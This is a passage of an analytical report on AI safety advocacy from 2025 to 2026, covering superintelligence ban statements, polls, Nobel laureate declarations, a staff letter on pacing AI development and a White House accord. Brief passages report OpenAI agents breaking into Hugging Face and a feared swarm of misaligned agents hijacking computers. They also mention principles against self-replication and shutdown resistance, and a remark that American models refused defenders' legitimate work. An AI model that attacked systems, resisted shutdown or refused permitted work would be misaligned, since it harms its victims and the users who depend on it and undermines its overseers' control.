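The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had already signed the Global Call. The five Nobel laureates who signed included Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Beatrice Fihn, who led the nuclear abolition campaign ICAN when it won the Peace Prize.

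The signatories' published reasons differ. Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and wanted scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people and the public to have more say. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, thought developers must first know that the technology could not escape human control. Both men see the ban as a stage on the way to a form of superintelligence they might accept.

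The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the first condition can never be met and the ban is permanent. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, an early Trump supporter, called building superintelligence dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising, which applies more to chatbots already on sale than to superintelligence as the preamble defines it.

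Supporters of the statement disagreed on whether it called for a ban. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. On Russell's reading, the statement resembles medicine licensing, which requires a company to prove safety first but does not ban medicines in general.

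The range of signatories mattered most in American politics. Castanet reported that the organisers hoped to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treated the signatures as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right, though FLI funds Transformer's publisher. The statement did not move the White House, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk. A week earlier, its AI czar, David Sacks, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering.

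More than 700 people had signed on launch day, according to Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* soon counted more than 1,300, and the defence of the text mentioned above gave 32,214. By November 2025 the Center for AI Safety put the figure above 50,000. The Future of Life Institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

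### The American poll

FLI released the results of a poll alongside the statement. For the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults in the United States by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. This timeline is disputed, and reading it probably made some respondents more cautious.

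Thirty per cent of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. These two groups make up the 64 per cent in FLI's headlines. Sixteen per cent accepted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and the pollsters classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous. On advanced AI in general, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64 per cent support for an immediate pause until developers prove safety.

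FLI overstated these results. Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone as an opponent except the 5 per cent who chose development "as quickly as possible", including the about 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes and those who had no opinion. FLI also wrote that the 64 per cent wanted scientific agreement on safety first, but the pollster's summary mentions confirmation of safety without specifying who would confirm it.

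A later Future of Life Institute poll used wording much closer to the statement's. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 per cent agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9 per cent disagreed. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce agreement, so true support may be somewhat lower, but opposition was small in both polls.

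The respondents who knew most about what AI could already do were the most worried. Among those who scored high on a test of this knowledge, 79 per cent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored low. By contrast, 46 per cent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52 per cent of those who worked in AI.

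Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national agencies a close second, and the companies fourth. The public was thus more willing than FLI to specify who should decide.

### A forbidden object and an open procedure

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence specifies what to prohibit but leaves everything else open, whereas the Global Call sets a deadline and leaves negotiators to decide what to prohibit. A diplomat could act on the Global Call immediately by inviting other governments to a meeting, but would not know what to put on the agenda. A legislator who supported the FLI statement would know what a bill should prohibit but would have to write all of its provisions.

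The Global Call's organisers had left out the word "extinction" for fear of losing heads of state. FLI put "potential human extinction" at the end of its preamble, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security risks, and Robinson, Mullen and Rice still signed. This is only weak evidence that the Global Call's organisers were too cautious, because FLI was not mainly recruiting heads of state and its signatories could think of themselves as endorsing only the one-sentence statement, not the preamble.

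FLI's choice makes the demand easier to explain on television and easier to separate from a general attack on AI, which had been a problem for the 2023 pause letter. According to Diario Extra, Tegmark told AFP that one could support stronger AI tools to cure cancer and still oppose superintelligence. The defence of the statement adds that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so on their own view a sensible ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

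### Nothing, or a world authority

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He thought that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and the ban would be ineffective. Global coordination would require an organisation with the power to stop research everywhere, and Ball asked people to consider how bad that would be. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

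Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also thought a statement of values could come before plans, and asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Another defender pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without handing power to a central body.

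Tegmark is right that campaigns demand a ban before its terms are defined. Landmine campaigners did so years before negotiators in Oslo settled on a definition. But Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement. They also protect a country's own children whatever its neighbours do, while a national ban on superintelligence could not protect people from systems built elsewhere. Enforcement therefore comes up much earlier in a campaign against superintelligence.

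Still, there is an alternative to Ball's two outcomes, in which the United States and China each police their own companies and check on the other, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles. Few firms can train frontier models, and they depend on a handful of chip suppliers. The arrangement would need better verification methods than anyone has now and the support of both governments, but not a world authority. Neither government had asked for such an arrangement when the statement appeared.

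Ball's other, stronger complaint was about the conditions, which had allowed Bengio and Fry to sign the same text. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had opposed superintelligence permanently. A ban "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, because he supposed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

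Eleven months later FLI named its enforcers. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written when he was FLI's chief executive and published during the UN General Assembly, asked every country to do four things at once:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee before development and again before release that their systems are safe and controllable
- make companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable for significant harm
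- halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research that produces more capable AI
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market

This is an answer to Ball, because national regulators would do the work and nobody would have to create a global one. It is also a much larger request than the original sentence. A licence that requires a guarantee of control could amount to a ban, as could the safety cases that the Venice signatories proposed. Countries without frontier developers could only threaten to close their markets, which would not stop a company's internal research. The US government, which has the most power over the companies, was not interested. Aguirre's own page records Trump's rejection that week of any international scheme to govern AI.

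### The Declaration and the Assembly

In late January 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought about 90 political and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. Attack of the Fanboy, citing a report in The Verge, wrote that the attendees did not know who else was coming until they arrived. They ratified FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published on 4 March. Signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, which include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm.

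One principle repeats the Statement on Superintelligence with a small change. It requires consensus that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, whereas the statement requires consensus that they *will*. The new condition is easier to meet, because scientists might accept that a safe method exists without trusting any company to use it. The change may be accidental, but a regulator would have to choose between the two wordings.

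Another principle partly fills the gap in the original by prohibiting developers from designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Testers can look for some of these abilities in a model today, and the list overlaps with the Global Call's examples.

The new endorsers came largely from outside AI. They included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation; the American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the conservative Institute for Family Studies; and several parents' groups. Their main concerns are jobs and children. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports polling in which 77 per cent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, and 69 per cent supported the ban on superintelligence.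 This order fits Keck and Sikkink's finding that harm to vulnerable people is the easiest cause to campaign on. FLI gained allies this way, but the prohibition became one of many demands.

The Pro-Human Assembly followed in Washington on 15 September 2026. FLI claims more than 650 participants on its homepage, while WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported nearly 300 people in the ballroom where Sanders and Bannon spoke. Sanders, the left-wing senator, announced a bill with Congressman Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently, without the statement's conditions. He also hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI.

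Bannon spoke straight after him. He told the audience that they were not "doomers", but that AI executives should not be free to do whatever they want. He wanted to restrict exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send every Chinese national in American laboratories home. WKAR saw little agreement between the two on how to regulate AI.

Two Democrats in Congress took up the subject. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. That autumn, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer had warned that it was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Bannon's signature had not persuaded Republican leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium days before the Assembly because he thought China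 would overtake the United States.

### An international coalition or an American one

In its press release, FLI referred to "a growing global consensus", but the poll behind this claim covered only Americans. A Pew Research Center survey from the same month, mentioned by Gizmodo, asked people in many countries about AI in daily life. It found more concern than excitement globally, with Americans the most concerned. An American poll is therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere and probably overstates global support for the campaign.

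The signatories were more international than the poll. They included British and European parliamentarians, a papal adviser, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and two of Canada's best-known scientists. Even so, of the 25 or so signatories named in the press release, which was not the full list, about 15 are American and none are from China. Reporters found the coalition of Bannon and Rice remarkable, for reasons that take some knowledge of American politics to understand.

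The initiatives that followed the Statement were even more American. Most of the organisations that endorsed the Declaration work in the United States, with a few exceptions such as the British group ControlAI and PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports that Aguirre opened the New Orleans meeting by claiming that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted regulation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the Declaration a guide for "ordinary Americans" and ran advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which elected a senator that November. After the vote, FLI said the pro-human movement was winning.

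This strategy is defensible because the United States is critical to any rule on superintelligence. A movement that could change American law would do more than a hundred signatures from countries without a frontier developer.

But a movement that has to keep Bannon and his followers on board will find it hard to ask for cooperation with China. The joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists came from the kind of exchange that Bannon wants to end. The one-sentence statement of October 2025 does not mention China. This omission helped make the coalition possible, but it postponed disagreement about China, whose government's consent the members would also need.

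## Nobel laureates and former leaders as signatories

Nobel laureates and former heads of government do not have to hold a domestic movement together or win another election, so they can ask for a treaty with China more easily than a coalition that includes Steve Bannon can. Several had already signed the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. In 2026 laureates met twice in or near Rome and produced their own texts, and by the second meeting their demands were much stricter.

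### The Rome Declaration

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer estate, from 14 to 16 July 2026. It grew out of the nuclear disarmament movement. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), one of its two initiators was International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Peace Prize in 1985. The other was the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which had brought about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts to Chicago a year earlier. Pugwash, a network through which scientists from rival countries have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957, was an organising partner.

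More than 200 people attended, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). The number of laureates is less certain. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) gives 30, including organisations that have won the prize. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration at Rome's city hall.

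The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration, calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It does not define "reckless", so a nuclear-armed state could put AI into its early-warning system and describe the work as careful. It also says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. This rule is clear, but Washington and Beijing had already accepted the principle.

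The participants wrote that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, and no government should permit it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". This wording would let a company proceed if it believed it had those means. The participants also asked governments and companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI by setting up shared mechanisms, such as verification, that would "enable" it. Developers would have to publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability if the models broke them, though a company could reduce its liability by publishing undemanding principles.

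The same people were far more demanding about nuclear weapons. They called for negotiations on verifiable and irreversible elimination within an agreed timetable and, until then, lower alert levels and longer decision times. The disarmament movement has had decades to work out what it wants from nuclear-armed states. On AI institutions, the declaration could recommend only more research and dialogue. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules.

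### The December declaration

The World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace is a separate series of meetings with its own secretariat. It held its twentieth edition in Rome from 2 to 4 December 2026, with AI as the theme. WLTV's *Preserving humanity in the age of AI* announced more than 20 laureates, along with Stuart Russell and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. According to Fera's *L’IA corre troppo* (2026), participants approved a final declaration by acclamation on the last day. Ira Helfand, a doctor from IPPNW, read it out.

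The table compares the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's demands with the December ones, as the Italian news agency ANSA reported them in *La dichiarazione dei Nobel per la Pace, 'stop all'Ia senza regole'*.

| Subject | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | None of the fully automated kind without means to monitor and halt it | Immediate freeze unless developers can demonstrate safety to an independent third party; a treaty ban on the full kind |
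| Other frontier AI | Governments and companies to enable a coordinated slowdown | The same freeze; strict limits on capabilities; isolation from the internet until final safety approval |
| Nuclear command | Treaty against "reckless integration" | Binding ban on any further integration |
| Autonomous weapons | No specific demand | Binding ban on those that remove meaningful human judgment from lethal force |
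| Institutions | Support for the UN's scientific panel; research on new institutions | International agency with power to verify and enforce |

The freeze is conditional on proof of safety, but the laureates also wrote that nobody can currently provide that proof, so for now it would be a ban. The scientists who proposed safety cases in Venice had implied as much without saying so. To make such proof possible, the laureates propose publicly funded safety research modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because a few companies hold the powerful AI systems that researchers would need to study. ANSA's opening sentence links the CERN model to the treaty, but the declaration proposes it only for research.

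Read literally, a freeze on the "use" of frontier technologies would also withdraw chatbots that people already rely on. The laureates may not have meant this, but a minister would have to ask whether they did. They also called for an end to all military use of AI, which goes further than Stop Killer Robots, which would ban only some autonomous weapons.

The laureates called for a binding treaty, negotiated under the UN and based on the Global Call. The Global Call's organisers had deliberately left the choice of red lines to negotiators, but the laureates proposed capability limits and a ban on full self-improvement. Banning only "full" self-improvement leaves a loophole for token human involvement, as does the Global Call's example on self-improvement. The timing was also awkward, because the laureates' request that governments open negotiations came four weeks before the Global Call's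 deadline for finishing them.

Events since the summer were probably part of the reason for the stricter wording. The demand for isolation from the internet closely resembles the one in the October letter from some 400 scientists. But the two meetings also had different organisers and participants, and the July text had to suit nuclear specialists from more than 30 institutions. It is therefore unclear how far anyone changed their mind between July and December. Adoption by acclamation makes this harder to judge, because it does not record which participants agreed.

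### People and methods from nuclear disarmament

Helfand's organisation helped start the July meeting, and he read out the December text. In July, Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, said that AI was already entering nuclear weapons systems, that nobody could reverse this, and that governments must therefore eliminate the weapons. The Rome Declaration calls for elimination but does not give her reason for it. By December the laureates had adopted much of her argument. They acknowledged that existing integration might be impossible to undo, and added that human control was not enough because people are fallible and nuclear weapons are dangerous with or without AI.

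The veterans also brought a preference for prohibition over careful management. IPPNW launched ICAN, which campaigned for the nuclear ban treaty without waiting for nuclear-armed states. The December declaration reflects the same preference, and the laureates urged all states to join the nuclear ban.

This makes it harder for the two critical states, the United States and China, to agree. They have jointly promised human control of nuclear weapons, but the laureates now call human control insufficient. Both governments also reject the nuclear ban treaty. An official in either government who wanted to limit AI in nuclear command could have quoted the July text on that point, but would find the December text hard to use.

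The alliance gives disarmament groups a new audience and an urgent argument, and it gives AI campaigners partners that know how UN treaties are made. IPPNW's Peace and Health Blog presented the July meeting mainly as a call to abolish nuclear weapons, with AI as an additional reason. Pugwash and IPPNW partly make up for the absence of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International from the Global Call's list of supporters.

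### The Elders and the uses of a famous name

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, had taken up AI before either assembly. After the 2024 Seoul summit, Mary Robinson, then the group's chair, said that governments could not leave AI safety to voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries, and The Elders asked for binding global rules. Former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf signed another of the group's appeals.

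*Mandela's Legacy in Action* (Austin, 2026) describes a further call that the group issued in London on 27 March 2026. The signatories included The Elders' chair and former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, former prime ministers Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and Helen Clark of New Zealand, and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a broader understanding of AI safety that covers social, political and economic effects, and for the UN to have an essential role. Santos and Robinson also signed the Global Call. In July, Santos and another member of The Elders, the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, signed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration.

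Campaigners recruit laureates and former leaders partly for news coverage. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, said that the July declaration was particularly important because laureates had signed it (Taboada and Torres Fonseca 2026, *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*). Reporters can see that as a story without understanding recursive self-improvement. But celebrity can also draw coverage away from the campaigners' demand. ANSA's report on the December declaration turns in its third sentence to the awards that the summit gave to the actor Theo James and others.

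Former leaders can also get meetings with serving officials. Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* included a photograph of Santos with Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy. At the December summit, Pope Leo XIV addressed delegates, and Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, held up the laureates as an example to young people. All three are sympathetic, but none regulates a frontier developer. After reading out their own declaration, the summit's young participants asked the laureates to put them in touch with someone who could act on it.

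Well-known signatories can give a cautious government political cover. A minister who proposes limits on AI can attribute the idea to former heads of government from several continents, which sounds safer than quoting activists. The best evidence that this works would be a minister who cited the laureates while doing something that a powerful ally opposed. Neither laureates nor former leaders face voters, so they can recommend a slowdown without answering for lost investment, but nobody can vote them out if the advice is bad. A former president also cannot commit a successor. The members of The Elders who signed the London call governed Colombia, Norway, New Zealand, Mongolia and Ireland, none of which is home to a leading frontier AI developer.

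### Whether endorsements change minds

Experiments on other subjects give some idea of when expert endorsement works. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reports that 90 per cent of 9,650 Czech doctors surveyed trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50 per cent. The researchers told a random subset of 2,101 adults the true figure. Over the following nine months, vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher than among the rest.

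For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang surveyed about 4,260 Americans and told a random subset that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The message hardly changed views of the candidates, but Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less and were considerably less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines.

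The Czech doctors had relevant expertise, and the survey showed what proportion of them agreed. A laureates' declaration lists only supporters, so a reader cannot tell whether the other laureates disagreed or were not asked. AI campaigners might do better with a representative survey of AI researchers, if the results favoured them. Zhang's results suggest that endorsement becomes risky when people see the question as partisan. Recruiting signatories across parties, as the Future of Life Institute did, may reduce that risk, while adding nuclear abolition to a text on AI may increase it. Neither experiment concerned treaties or measured the effect on officials, whom the laureates most want to persuade.

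### Authority outside one's field

A Nobel Prize in medicine or peace does not qualify anyone to judge how dangerous an AI system is. Geoffrey Hinton is an exception because he won the physics prize for work on neural networks. The usual reply is that demanding a treaty is a political judgement about who should carry a risk and who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who has negotiated peace, as Juan Manuel Santos did with Colombia's FARC guerrillas, may know more about such judgements than most computer scientists.

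The reply defends the July text well, since that text consists mostly of such judgements, but it works less well for the December text. Capability limits and isolation from the internet are technical remedies, and whether they would work is a question for engineers. Helfand also cited experts who thought there might be only seven to twelve months left to act, and according to Fera the declaration repeated an AI company chief executive's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI would destroy human civilisation. Being a doctor does not qualify Helfand to vouch for such figures, so their reliability depends on the people who supplied them.

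The reply also has a problem, because if the demand is purely political, a laureate's opinion counts for no more than any other informed citizen's, and the campaigns would have little reason to put the prize next to the name. They do so because readers take it as a sign of knowledge or good judgement. The practical answer is for specialists and laureates to sign together, as Bengio and the former leaders did in March.

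### The same names again

Many signatories of the Global Call had already signed the Beijing red lines, as Transformer noted at the time. Santos signed three texts in the ten months to July 2026. Officials would learn nothing new about his views from a fourth or fifth signature, and editors would have less reason to report it. The December summit added to the excess of appeals. Besides the laureates' declaration, the audience heard one from the young participants and another on interfaith dialogue, and Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia asked everyone to sign an updated version of the Vatican-backed 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics.

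Repetition does less harm when the demand changes or when new people sign. The December text makes new demands, for a freeze and an agency, which are news even from familiar names. There is less evidence of new support, since about 20 laureates attended in Chicago in 2025 and the July count of 30 includes organisations. Campaigners can also argue that repetition is useful because officials change jobs, and a minister appointed this year may never have read last year's letter.

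Nobel laureates have long made such appeals about nuclear weapons. They issued warnings at Mainau, on Lake Constance, in 1955 and again in 2024, before the Chicago and Rome texts, and nine states still have the weapons. Matthew Evangelista credited contacts between scientists with changing Soviet policy. Unlike the appeals, many of these contacts took place at Pugwash meetings, where the same people talked privately for years and could explain to their own governments what the other side might accept. The closest equivalent for AI is the series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.

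## AI company employees and executives as signatories

Signatures from AI company staff are valuable to campaigners because these staff build and test frontier models themselves, while Nobel laureates and former presidents depend on other people for what they know about the technology. One member of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* team worked on contacts with AI companies, and some of the staff who signed recruited others. Signatories include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was added later.

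Staff had spoken out before, at some risk. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies at fault. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed a letter about the whole industry, and their employers praised it.

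### Pacing the Frontier

Staff of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signatories cite AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They warn that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of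 automated AI development".

The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was why so many people signed. The drafters distinguished preparing for a slowdown from ordering one, used "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. Dean Ball had attacked the *Statement on Superintelligence* because he saw no acceptable way to enforce it, but he signed this letter after joining OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought that failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

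The signatories were more senior than those of any earlier staff letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed with several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the two top research executives at OpenAI, also signed, along with Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the chief scientists of Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* also mentions Microsoft and Mistral, the latter being the only non-American company it names. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing, according to thezvi.

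Andrew Trask, whose tally thezvi reproduces, divided the early signatures by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee counts are rough and include non-research staff, but the order of the companies is still informative. Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Signing was therefore easiest where the share of signatories was highest. But Anthropic also recruits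 people who worry about AI, so the figures do not show whether staff signed out of conviction or because it was safe to.

Signing the letter shows only that someone wants the option of slowing down, and the signatories also disagree. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said in a comment on the letter's website that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it.

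The campaigns overlap here too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as non-profits that helped organise the letter. Encode had already signed the Global Call. Zaremba, Pachocki and Dawn Song, who is now a vice-president at Meta, signed both the letter and the Global Call.

### What the executives asked for

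On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI progress had been speeding up since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

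He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

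Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei warned that parts of the second would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products. He wanted to keep restrictions on chips for China and stop Chinese firms from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them during a pause.

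Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's concern, since a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Before the staff letter appeared, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for an international standards body for new models. Gold reported that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported his idea.

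On 23 September the executives took their case to the UN Security Council, at a meeting convened by France. Yoshua Bengio was due to speak first, then Altman, with Amodei and Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, joining remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei's requests were more specific. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists agreements to ban the use of AI for developing biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. The proposed ban is a full red line on the use of AI, and the only one that any of the executives requested at the meeting.

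Delangue, by contrast, told the meeting that his company had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with the help of a Chinese model because American tools refused more of what it needed them to do, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Limits on a model's abilities can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected a global regulatory scheme at the same meeting.

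### The White House accord

Six days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the arrangement.

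Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duties. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light-touch approach that the president called self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and against what standard. The signatories conceded only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

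None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Huang, whose company sells the chips that others use to train their models, could sign without endorsing a slowdown. Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in what each company builds, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

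Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to pace AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Until then, campaigners could reasonably have concluded that the call for pacing had led only to a promise to hire auditors. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one, and a regulator could extend the wait.

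### Staff, executives and campaigners compared

| Text | Binding or voluntary | Pause or pacing | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No rule yet, only a request for US support | Tools to slow down later | Left open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Voluntary at Anthropic; governments to require it of others | Pacing, with no halt to training | Embedded outside evaluators |
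| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Neither | Company staff and an outside auditor |
| Amodei, November 2026 | US law | Waiting period between models | Independent testers and embedded evaluators; government may block a model |
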